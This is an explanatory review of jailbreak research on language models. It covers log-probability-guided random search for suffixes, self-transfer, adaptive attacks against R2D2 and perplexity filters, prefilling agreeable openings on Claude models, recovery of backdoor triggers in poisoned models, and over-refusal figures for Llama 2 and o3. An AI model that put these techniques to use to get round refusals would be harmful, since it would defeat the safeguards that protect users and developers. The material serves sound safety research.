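# Simple jailbreaks and the limits of refusal training in language models

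## How models are trained to refuse, and how refusals are tested

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Companies that offer chat assistants rely on it because their models learn some things from web text that the companies do not want them to pass on, such as how malware works. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and some of the early ones were elaborate role-playing scripts.

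Three papers showed that much simpler inputs also work. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) searched for effective prompts using the probabilities a model gives to its own next words, and for some models they wrote the start of the answer themselves. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded harmful requests as questions about the past. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) asked ordinary-sounding questions on the same subject as a harmful one. The targets were leading models of the time, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

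The first two papers, from April and July 2024, came from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Maksym Andriushchenko earned his doctorate there under Nicolas Flammarion and stayed as a postdoctoral researcher. He now leads an AI safety and alignment group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany. The Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen* gives the start date as September 1, 2025. The third paper, from December 2024, has five authors, all at Google DeepMind.

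### From next-token prediction to refusal

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software running the model picks a token, appends it to the text, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, as Chao, Robey and colleagues set out in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). For an answer made of the tokens t₁ to t_L:

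Pr(answer | prompt) = Pr(t₁ | prompt) × Pr(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × Pr(t_L | prompt, t₁, …, t_L₋₁)

Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, because they can then add instead of multiplying. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a particular next token, and it is closer to zero when the token is more likely. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 100% has a log-probability of 0, one with 50% has about −0.7, and one with 2% has about −3.9.

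Every token depends on all the tokens before it, so the opening of an answer strongly affects the rest. A refusal is likely after "I'm sorry, but" and unlikely after "Sure, here is". The same prompt can also get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next, because the software normally draws each token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is.

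Learning to predict web text does not by itself teach a model to refuse requests. Developers train models to do this afterwards, mostly with some mix of three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, people write example requests and the answers they want, and training makes the tokens of those answers more probable. *Llama 2* (2023), by Hugo Touvron and colleagues, describes how Meta used this method. Annotators wrote prompts they thought would draw an unsafe reply, then wrote the safe reply the model should have given. The team stopped after a few thousand of these demonstrations because the model was already writing safe answers that were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

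Touvron and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators wrote a prompt, read several answers from the model and chose the safest. A second model, the reward model, learned from these choices to score answers, and further training pushed the language model towards answers that scored well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also learns from comparisons between answers but needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the original model as the reference point. For each harmful prompt, for example, *QA-LIGN* (2025) used an answer from a safety-tuned Llama model as the preferred one and an answer from an uncensored version of the same model as the rejected one.

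The Llama 2 team trained six versions of the model with increasing shares of its roughly 100,000 safety examples, alongside a fixed set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples. As the share of safety examples grew, scores on risky prompts improved markedly, but over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, also increased. The over-refusal rate stayed near 0.05% on ordinary prompts but was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that the team had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", which is a sweet.

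Whatever the method, the training examples can cover only a small part of the ways people might word harmful requests, even though public safety datasets such as WildJailbreak now hold more than 100,000 entries, according to *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026). Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that refusal training has to generalize from a few examples per harmful behavior. The refusals vary even less than the requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that in a sample of 256 examples from one safety dataset, most of the answers containing a refusal opened with it and then gave a reason. If that pattern is typical, much of what the model learns may concern the first few words of its answer.

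OpenAI has since described the weakness of this approach in its own models. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that the company had traditionally trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seems to intend. They gave o3 two versions of a technical question about setting off pyrotechnic material, both asking for the same information. The model fully answered the neutrally worded version and refused the more suspicious-sounding one. For GPT-5, the company changed the training reward to a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer therefore receives no reward however useful it is, and a safe partial answer can receive more than a bare refusal. The three papers of 2024 mostly concern models from before this change.

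### The formal definition, and what the attacker can see

Andriushchenko and colleagues put the attacker's task in one line, which the past-tense paper repeats:

find P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), R) = YES

R is the harmful request. P is the prompt the attacker sends, which can be any sequence of tokens. LLM is the model under attack, written as a function from one sequence of tokens to another, so LLM(P) is the model's answer. JUDGE is the model or rule that classifies whether the answer is a successful jailbreak. It takes the answer and R as inputs and returns YES or NO, even if it uses a finer scale internally.

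Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer trained a model to decline every request for a bread recipe, and that R is "Give me a recipe for rye bread". If R is sent unchanged, the model refuses and the judge returns NO. If P instead asks how village bakers once made rye bread, the model might answer with quantities and baking times. The judge should then return YES, although P never mentioned a recipe. This is why the judge compares the answer with R. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, deliberately withholds P from the judge because the attacker may have changed the wording too much for the prompt to show what the attacker wanted.

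Under this definition, an attacker needs only one working P, but a model fully resists R only if no possible sequence of tokens works, and nobody can try them all. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety. If the judge is accurate, a measured success rate is a lower bound on what attackers can achieve. The formula also doesn't require P to read naturally, and much early work produced prompts full of gibberish. Addepalli and colleagues narrow the search to natural prompts that stay close in meaning to the original harmful request, which they call the seed.

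How an attacker can search for P depends on their access to the model. With full access, often called white-box, the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and can compute exactly how a change in the prompt would change the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Llama 2 has this access. Some companies keep the weights private but let paying developers see log-probabilities for the tokens in an answer, as was the case for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o when Andriushchenko and colleagues tested them. Log-probabilities are less informative than weights, but they let an attacker measure whether a small change to a prompt has made a compliant opening more likely, even while the model is still refusing. With text-only access, often called black-box, the attacker sees only the answer, as with the Claude models in the same tests.

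Studies also differ in what they let the attacker change. Many models receive a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. Some services also let developers write the first words of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) allowed no changes to the system prompt or the message history. Xu and colleagues ruled out prefilling because they wanted to study failures that arise from the model's own behavior, while Andriushchenko and colleagues used it wherever Claude's interface offered it. Both choices are defensible, but success rates with and without prefilling measure different things, even for the same model.

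### The requests and the success rate

The three papers draw their harmful requests from two public sets. The older is AdvBench, which Andy Zou and colleagues built for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Its main part is 500 harmful behaviors written as instructions, on themes such as misinformation, discrimination and cybercrime. Many are near-copies of one another, so Chao, Robey and colleagues used a selection of 50. Andriushchenko and colleagues used the same 50 for their main results. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) still describes this selection as the most common benchmark for black-box jailbreaks.

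The other set belongs to JailbreakBench, a public benchmark from Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*; Andriushchenko is one of its authors. It has 100 requests, ten in each of ten categories:

- harassment and discrimination
- malware and hacking
- physical harm
- economic harm
- fraud and deception
- disinformation
- sexual and adult content
- privacy
- expert advice, meaning tailored legal, economic or medical advice
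- government decision-making

Of the 100 harmful requests, 55 were written for the benchmark, 18 came from AdvBench and 27 came from another earlier collection. Each is paired with a harmless request on the same topic, to identify models that refuse because of an alarming word. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna, an open model with much lighter safeguards, refused 9%. A low rate of successful jailbreaks on Llama 2 therefore partly reflects its tendency to refuse harmless requests too.

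The usual measure for both sets is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the judge rates at least one of a stated number of attempts as successful.

attack success rate = (requests with at least one YES in k attempts) ÷ (all requests in the set)

The measured success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts, k. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, one attempt would give a rate of 5% and twenty would give 64%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion allow twenty rewordings per request in their past-tense tests, which is reasonable for an attacker who can keep trying, but their figures do not show how often a single past-tense question works. Different judges can also give quite different rates for the same answers.

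The choice of requests also affects the measured success rate. When the JailbreakBench team ran the prompt-search attack of Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion against Llama 2, it succeeded on all 18 requests from AdvBench and on 85% of the 55 new ones. Against GPT-4, the figures were 89% and 73%. The team attributes such gaps mostly to the different mix of categories. Rates on the 50 AdvBench requests are therefore not interchangeable with rates on the 100 from JailbreakBench. Both sets are also small. Even if the requests were a random sample, which they are not, 50 successes out of 50 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Xu and colleagues object to relying on the success rate alone, because it doesn't show whether an attack works consistently from run to run or carries over to other models.

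### Two ways for safety training to fail

Most later work on why jailbreaks succeed starts from two failure modes that Wei and colleagues at Berkeley proposed in 2023. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two aims against the third. For example, a user could ask the model that declines bread recipes to begin its reply with "With pleasure!" and then give one. The model uses the opening because training has penalized it for refusing harmless instructions. After that opening, a recipe is a more likely continuation than a refusal. Wei and colleagues tried this kind of attack on GPT-4 with harmful requests, and it worked with an eager opening but stopped working when they replaced the opening with "Hello!".

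The second is mismatched generalization. A model learns its general abilities from a far larger and more varied body of text than its refusals, so it can understand some inputs that its safety training never covered. For example, someone could send the request for a bread recipe in Morse code. A capable model may have learned to read Morse from the web without ever seeing a Morse message refused, so it may answer. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that models trained on limited data tend to overfit, learning the patterns of their training examples more than the reason for refusing.

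Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not remove competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what the training rewards, and that it could worsen mismatched generalization if models' abilities grew faster than the range of the safety examples. The attacks they designed around these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts they evaluated, including all 32 in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. These results support the ideas as a guide for designing attacks, but they are weaker evidence that the ideas explain why models fail, since one prompt can exploit both weaknesses at once and researchers cannot tell from its success alone which one was responsible. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a prominent hypothesis and described the specific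 reasons for the failures as insufficiently understood.

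## Attacks fitted to each model and guided by its own word probabilities

When Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4 to begin with an eager phrase, they could only see whether it did. An attacker who can read a model's log-probabilities can also measure how likely that beginning is and keep adjusting the prompt to make it likelier. Andriushchenko and colleagues based the main attack in their April 2024 paper on this measurement. They placed each harmful request inside hand-written instructions and added a suffix, a string after the request that changes how the model responds. A program then searched for a suffix that made an agreeable beginning more likely.

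### The first word as a score

A search needs a score that improves as it gets closer to its goal. The log-probability of an agreeable first word, such as "Sure", is more useful than the judge's verdict because it shifts a little with almost every change to the prompt. Nearly every prompt gets a NO from the judge, so the verdict rarely shows whether the last change helped. The log-probability is also relevant to the goal, because the opening of an answer strongly affects the rest.

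To raise this number the team used random search, an old and very plain method of optimization. The program changes a few neighboring tokens at a random place in the suffix, sends the new prompt to the model and reads the log-probability of "Sure" as the first token of the answer. If the number has gone up, the program keeps the change. Otherwise it returns to the previous suffix and tries something else. Write R for the request with its surrounding instructions, S for the current suffix and S′ for the altered one. The program replaces S with S′ if

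log Pr("Sure" | R, S′) > log Pr("Sure" | R, S)

Suppose the model that declines bread recipes gives "Sure" a log-probability of −6.0 with the current suffix, a chance of about 0.25%. A random change raises it to −5.2, or about 0.55%. The model would still refuse more than 99 times in 100, and someone reading its answers would notice no difference, but the chance has more than doubled, so the program keeps the change. The next change lowers the log-probability to −5.6, or about 0.37%, so the program drops it. Six more gains as large as the first would raise the log-probability to −0.4, and the model would then begin with "Sure" about two times in three.

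The program doesn't need the model's weights. The 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues that introduced AdvBench aimed at similar openings, but its method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the weights to calculate which replacement tokens look most promising. Random search skips that calculation and tries random changes, so it uses less memory and can run against a model on a company's servers as long as the company returns log-probabilities. Almost all of the computation goes into running the model once per change. Testing 4,000 changes against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 took about 21 minutes on a single graphics processor.

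A high probability for the target first word doesn't count as a jailbreak by itself, because the model may still not give the attacker the answer they want. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that with very long suffixes a model would often begin with "Sure" and then answer an unrelated question. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), a group in Tübingen, later reimplemented the attack. They report in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that Google's Gemma-7B quickly reached a high probability for the target word but often refused immediately after it, though only when its system prompt stressed safety. Both groups had a judge read the finished answers.

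### Starting a hard search from an easier one

The success of a random search depends a good deal on its starting point. Andriushchenko and colleagues first ran the search on a request that the model complied with fairly easily, then used the resulting suffix as the starting point for harder requests to the same model, a method they call self-transfer. In the bread example, an attacker would first find a suffix that gets the model to explain how to make toast, then start from that suffix when searching for one that gets it to give a sourdough recipe.

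The old suffix often worked on the new request as it was or after a few changes. This suggests that a good suffix acts partly on the model's general readiness to refuse and only partly on the topic, although the team did not test that explanation. Self-transfer greatly shortened the search, with most requests needing fewer than 200 guesses and a whole experiment taking no more than a few hours.

The contribution of each part of the attack is clearest for Llama-2-Chat-7B, the smallest chat model in Meta's Llama 2 family. The hand-written prompt alone succeeded on none of the 50 AdvBench requests. Adding random search raised the attack success rate to 50%, and starting the search from an easier request raised it to 100%. The best earlier result on this model was 92%, from a method in which a second language model rewrites the request persuasively. That method needed ten attempts per request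 to reach 92%, and reached 46% with one.

| Model | Standard prompt alone | With random search | With search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 0% | not reported | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | 0% | not reported | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |

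All of these rates use GPT-4 as the judge. The Llama models were tested with Meta's safety system prompt, which makes them harder to jailbreak. Larger Llama 2 models showed no more resistance than smaller ones, and random search jailbroke the newer Llama 3 model without self-transfer.

The results in the last column reflect the hand-written prompt as well as the search. The team had refined the prompt on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it reached 100% without a suffix, and it also reached 100% without one on Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B. The paper reports no results from running the search on a bare request, so it doesn't show how well random search would work without the prompt.

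GPT-4 Turbo was harder to attack, mainly because its log-probabilities were noisy. The team sent it the same query 1,000 times with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed, which should make the output repeatable, but the log-probability of the first token still varied between calls. OpenAI had offered log-probabilities to developers since December 2023, but only for the twenty most likely tokens at each position. This limit mattered little because the prompt could usually bring "Sure" into the top twenty.

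Noise of this kind misleads a search that compares two readings. Suppose the true value is −6.0 and each reading can be off by 0.3 in either direction. The program may drop a change that improves the value to −5.9 because it reads as −6.2, and keep one that worsens it to −6.1 because it reads as −5.8. A reading that is too high by chance can also become the best score so far, and later improvements may then fail to beat it. Andriushchenko and colleagues write that the randomness made the search less effective. The search still helped raise the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 28% to 96%, and nobody can say how much the noise hurt it without a noise-free version of the model for comparison.

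### Fitting the attack to the model

The team varied its prompt, target word and method between models, but not between requests. An attack designed for the particular model or defense being tested is called an adaptive attack. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, models that label pictures. By 2014 researchers had shown that changes to an image too small for people to notice could make a classifier give the wrong label. Others then proposed defenses, but a defense could do well against every attack that existed when its designers tested it and still fail against one designed specifically for it. Florian Tramèr and colleagues, whose 2020 paper supplies the definition that Andriushchenko and colleagues use, were among those who argued for testing defenses with attacks made for them. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, together with Matthias Hein, published an attack on image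 classifiers in 2020 that also used random search.

R2D2 provides the clearest evidence for adapting attacks to each model among the language models Andriushchenko and colleagues tested. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, made this 7-billion-parameter model with adversarial training, which means generating attacks during training, in this case GCG suffixes, and teaching the model to refuse them. The training worked well against GCG, which succeeded on only 6% of requests in a separate evaluation. Andriushchenko and colleagues' standard prompt did little better, at 8%, and random search with self-transfer raised that only to 12%.

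The team reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one arrangement, a request followed by a suffix, so they switched to a prompt with a different structure, which included an example for the model to imitate. Its success rate was 90% without any search and 100% with it. R2D2's training had covered one family of strings thoroughly but did not carry over to a prompt with a different structure, which fits the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described.

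The new prompt did worse than the standard one on Llama-2-Chat-7B, where it reached 0% alone and 76% with search and self-transfer, compared with 100% for the standard prompt. A tester who used only one of these prompts on both models would have overestimated the safety of one of them.

Similarly, the standard prompt failed on every request to GPT-4o, and adding random search helped very little. The team then rewrote the prompt for GPT-4o by hand, watching the log-probabilities on a single example to see which changes helped. The custom prompt succeeded on 72% of the requests, and adding search with self-transfer raised this to 100%. Tested with only the standard prompt, GPT-4o would have looked much more robust than GPT-4 Turbo, on which that prompt worked 28% of the time. The Claude models needed other methods because they returned only text, without log-probabilities.

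Random search also won a 2024 competition on a related problem. The organizers had poisoned the safety training of five Llama-2-7B models so that adding a secret string, different for each model, to any request would switch off refusals. Contestants had to find strings with the same effect. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, list 12 valid entries. A reward model scored the answers for safety, and the lowest total won. The EPFL team came first with −33.4, compared with −37.7 for the real secret strings and 12.0 for no string at all. A blind search through a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens would have been hopeless, so the team compared the five models and kept the tokens whose internal representations differed most. For four of the models, this left between 33 and 62 candidates. Rando and colleagues point out that the two best entries both relied on comparing several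 sibling models, which a real investigator is unlikely to have.

### Do fixed tests overstate robustness?

Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude from these results that even a large suite of fixed attacks can make a model look much more robust than it is. Their example is HarmBench, a public suite of harmful requests and attacks that Mantas Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024. The strongest HarmBench attacks they cite succeeded on 30% of requests for Llama-2-Chat-13B, 38% for the 70B version, 59% for GPT-4 Turbo and 61% for R2D2. Their own attacks succeeded on 96% of requests for GPT-4 Turbo and 100% for the other three models.

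This comparison is loose because HarmBench uses different requests and a different judge, and both can change a success rate. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 30% and 100%, but they could explain some of it. The comparison also can't show that fitting the attack to the target caused the gap, because any strong new attack will beat a suite of older ones, fitted or not. A proper test would keep the requests, the judge and the basic attack the same, and vary only whether the attacker adapts it. The results on R2D2 and GPT-4o come close to this, but they cover only two models.

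Boreiko and colleagues ran such a test on ten models, although their main aim was to compare attacks fairly. Some attacks produce gibberish and others readable text, some need far more computing than others, and each paper had reported success under its own conditions. Research on image classifiers had made progress partly because the field agreed on how much an attacker may alter an image. The study, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, proposes a similar limit for text.

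The limit rests on counts of word pairs. The researchers took about a trillion tokens of books, web pages, scientific papers, Reddit posts and computer code, and counted how often each token followed each other token. From the counts they estimated the probability P of every pair:

P(second token | first token) = (times the pair occurs) ÷ (times the first token occurs)

If "bread" follows "rye" in one case out of twenty, the probability of that pair is 0.05. The study adds one to each pair's count so that a pair missing from the data doesn't get a probability of exactly zero. It then slides a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, along the prompt and computes the perplexity of each window, a measure of how unusual the text is:

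perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

A prompt is within the limit if the perplexity of every window stays below 38,276. This means, roughly, that the typical pair in a window may be as rare as one in 38,000. The researchers chose this limit so that 99.9% of natural text would pass. Models that predict longer stretches of text can also measure perplexity, but simple counts give the same value whichever model is under attack, and anyone can look up which pair made a prompt fail.

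They then ran five attacks with 300 HarmBench requests on ten open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama and Gemma families plus Starling and Vicuna. Every model had Llama 2's safety system prompt, and the attacker could neither change it nor write the start of the answer. Two of the attacks were GCG and the prompt with random search from the April 2024 paper. The other three are designed to produce readable text. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request, AutoDAN evolves a passage to put before it, and BEAST extends it with words to which a language model assigns high probability.

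The researchers measured each attack with no limit, with the limit applied to prompts made without regard to it, and with the limit applied to a version of the attack adapted to stay within it. The adapted random search accepted a change only if it raised the score and kept the prompt within the limit. The table gives the average success rate over the ten models.

| Attack | No limit | Limit, attack not adapted | Limit, attack adapted |
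|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(For GCG without adaptation the paper prints an average of 9%, but none of its ten rates is above 3% and they average about 1%.)

The first row is the best evidence I know of for the claim about fixed tests, because the requests, models and judge are the same. Prompts from the original random search failed on all ten models once the limit applied. Anyone who tested the limit with a stored collection of those prompts would have reported complete protection, even though the adapted attack succeeded on 82% of requests.

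The same study also gives reason to distrust the figure of 100%. On Llama-2-7B, random search reached 82% without the limit on unnatural text and 63% with it, compared with 100% in the April 2024 paper. On Gemma-7B the rates were 46% and 45%, again compared with 100%, so almost all of the gap for Gemma must come from other differences between the tests. The Tübingen group used different requests and a different judge, gave Gemma a safety system prompt that the earlier team had not used, and had the judge check fewer answers during the attack. They also set the temperature to zero, so the attack could not succeed through a lucky random answer. The earlier team achieved 100% on 50 particular requests under favorable conditions, and that rate doesn't carry over unchanged to other conditions.

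The judge's errors explain only a little of these results. Two of the researchers labeled 2,000 answers by hand without knowing which attack or model had produced them, and the judge's labels matched theirs 92% of the time. The judge missed 18% of the answers they considered successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 4% of the rest as successful, so the true rates for the stronger attacks may be somewhat higher than the table shows.

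The attacks succeeded less often than earlier papers had reported, but their ranking did not change. Even within the limit, random search did far better than the three attacks designed to produce readable text. Newer models were no better at resisting attacks. The adapted attack succeeded on 96% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, against 63% for the older Llama-2-7B, which surprised the researchers because they expected later models to have had more safety training. Llama 2's tendency to refuse harmless requests may partly explain the difference.

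A stricter limit gives more protection but rejects more ordinary text. When the researchers tightened it so that it rejected 5% of natural text, random search struggled to get above a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. Even the looser limit has trouble outside English, because its counts come from mostly English text. It rejected one of the 300 HarmBench requests in English, but 29% of them in German translation and 69% in Finnish.

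Staying within the limit also raised the median amount of computing for an attack on Llama-2-7B by only about half, measured on the first 50 requests. The researchers tried a second filter that used Llama 2's own predictions to measure how unusual a prompt was. The adapted attack succeeded just as often, on 62% of requests, but needed about seven times as much computing as with no filter. Boreiko and colleagues think this kind of increase creates a false sense of security, because a tester with a small computing budget would give up and report that the model is robust. The increase does protect against real attackers if their computing budgets are also small, but not necessarily against others.

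The argument for fixed tests is that they need few resources, anyone can repeat them, and every model faces the same attack. An adaptive test depends on the skill and patience of the people running it, so a low success rate may mean a robust model or an unimaginative tester. In the Tübingen study, for example, the group's first attempts to fit random search to the limit were weaker than the final version, which they settled on after discussing it with the attack's designers. Earlier researchers had mostly failed to get optimized suffixes past perplexity filters, even on models with light safeguards, and had drawn more optimistic conclusions about the filters. AI agents can now do some of this work, and the attack algorithms they devised for *Claudini* (March 2026) outperformed the existing ones.

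The claim seems right about defenses that target a known kind of attack, such as R2D2's training or a filter for unusual text, where the error from fixed tests can be almost as large as the scale allows. The size of the error is less certain for a model with ordinary refusal training, because the comparisons with HarmBench reflect differences in requests and judges as well as the effect of adaptation. A fixed suite can still show that one model is weaker than another against the attacks it contains, but not that either model would withstand an attacker who studies that model first.

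### Access to log-probabilities in late 2026

OpenAI no longer returns log-probabilities for some of its strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, does not support log-probabilities or custom temperature settings. The November entry for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't mention them.

A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates the removal of log-probabilities to o1-preview, the first of the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Developers in another thread there, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, found that several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 still returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, though some requests for the alternatives to the chosen token ended in server errors.

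Google also restricted access to log-probabilities, and did so more abruptly. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini models on the company's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. Developers report in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 and then stopped. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, whether this was a bug. The reply was that the models were working as intended and that the 3.X generation no longer returns log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic was already withholding them in 2024.

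An attacker therefore can't run the 2024 search directly on GPT-6 Astra or the newer Gemini models, because they don't provide the log-probabilities it needs. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute every log-probability exactly, without the noise that OpenAI's servers added. Suffixes found on such a model sometimes work on others. Boreiko and colleagues optimized suffixes on Llama-2-7B and tried them on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, where many still succeeded. Among the large models they tried, the suffixes succeeded least often on Llama-3.1-405B, whose weights are public. Withholding log-probabilities blocks the most direct attack on a model but doesn't make the model better at refusing.

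## Writing the first words of the model's answer

Prefilling lets a developer supply the first words of the model's answer. An attacker can use it to write an opening that agrees to the request, whereas random search only makes such an opening more likely. In 2024 Anthropic offered prefilling for Claude, while OpenAI had no equivalent for its models.

Anthropic's guide from that period, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommends prefilling for mundane purposes such as fixing the format of an answer, skipping introductory remarks and keeping Claude in character during role-play. If a program needs data in JSON, a standard format that usually starts with a curly bracket, the developer writes the bracket and Claude goes straight to the data. In another example, the developer asks for Claude's favorite color and begins the answer by saying that an AI has none but would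 pick green "because", so Claude only has to supply the reason.

The model treats the supplied words as earlier tokens of its own answer and computes the next token from them in the usual way. If the developer writes the first k tokens, the probability of the rest is:

Pr(rest | prompt, t₁ … t_k) = Pr(t_k₊₁ | prompt, t₁ … t_k) × … × Pr(t_L | prompt, t₁ … t_L₋₁)

The product no longer includes the factors for the first k tokens, where a refusal normally begins. Suppose the model that declines bread recipes starts 99% of its answers with "I'm sorry". If a developer begins the answer with "With pleasure! For one rye loaf, take", that 99% no longer matters. The model could still break off and apologize after "take", but few texts do that, and a quantity of flour is much more likely to come next.

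### Results on Claude in 2024

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested seven Claude models on the 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. Claude returned no log-probabilities, so they first used a suffix that random search had found on GPT-4. They then prefilled each answer with a phrase agreeing to the request. Both attacks also used their hand-written prompt, usually with its fixed instructions moved into the system prompt. They made up to 100 attempts per request, at a temperature of one so that Claude's answers varied.

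| Model | Borrowed suffix, 100 attempts | Prefilling, 1 attempt | Prefilling, 10 attempts | Prefilling, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 54% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 2.0 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 14% | 64% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
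| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(For Claude 3 Haiku with one attempt, the paper prints 96% in one place and 100% in another.)

Prefilling reached a 100% success rate on every model, taking ten attempts or fewer on six of the seven and many more on Claude 2.1. If each request to Claude 2.1 had the same independent 14% chance per attempt, ten attempts would have succeeded on about 78% of them. The measured rate after ten attempts was 64%, which is consistent with some requests being harder than others, though 50 requests are too few to be sure. The final 100% for this model is too high because the judge counted some useless answers as jailbreaks.

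The prefilling columns include the effect of the hand-written prompt, and the team also measured the two parts separately, with one attempt each. On Claude 3 Opus, the prompt alone succeeded on no requests, prefilling alone on 64% and the two together on 76%. On Claude 2.0, the prompt alone succeeded on 92%, and adding prefilling did not improve on that. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the combination succeeded on 100%, compared with 48% for the prompt alone and 36% for prefilling alone. With ten attempts, the success rate of prefilling alone ranged from 54% on Claude 2.1 to 98% on Claude 3 Haiku. Prefilling an agreeable opening was therefore a strong attack, but it did not always work. When it failed, Claude either went back on the opening or wrote something the judge did not accept as a jailbreak.

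The borrowed suffix was much less reliable. In a single attempt it raised the success rate on Claude 3 Haiku from 0% to 68%, but on Claude 2.0 the prompt worked as well without it. The success rate with the suffix was 0% on Claude 3 Opus and Claude 2.1, but this is weak evidence that these models resist suffixes in general, since the team had fitted this one to GPT-4 and could not fit another to Claude.

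### Shallow safety alignment

In June 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind offered an explanation for why both prefilling and suffixes work. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argued that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to start a refusal. They called this shallow safety alignment. A deeply aligned model, in their terms, could recover and refuse even after a harmful beginning.

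The first evidence is that refusals usually begin with the same few words. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

They then prefilled the answers of base models, which are trained to predict text but have had no safety training, with refusals. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When its answers began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%, close to the 0% of the safety-trained version. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Shorter openings worked less well. With only "I apologize", both models still gave harmful answers about 14% of the time. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that people who say they cannot do something rarely go on to do it. Training can therefore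 make a model look safe in tests by teaching it little more than to begin its answers with a refusal.

To see whether real training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models, token by token, along harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as they disagree:

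KL at position k = Σ P_trained(token) × log( P_trained(token) ÷ P_base(token) )

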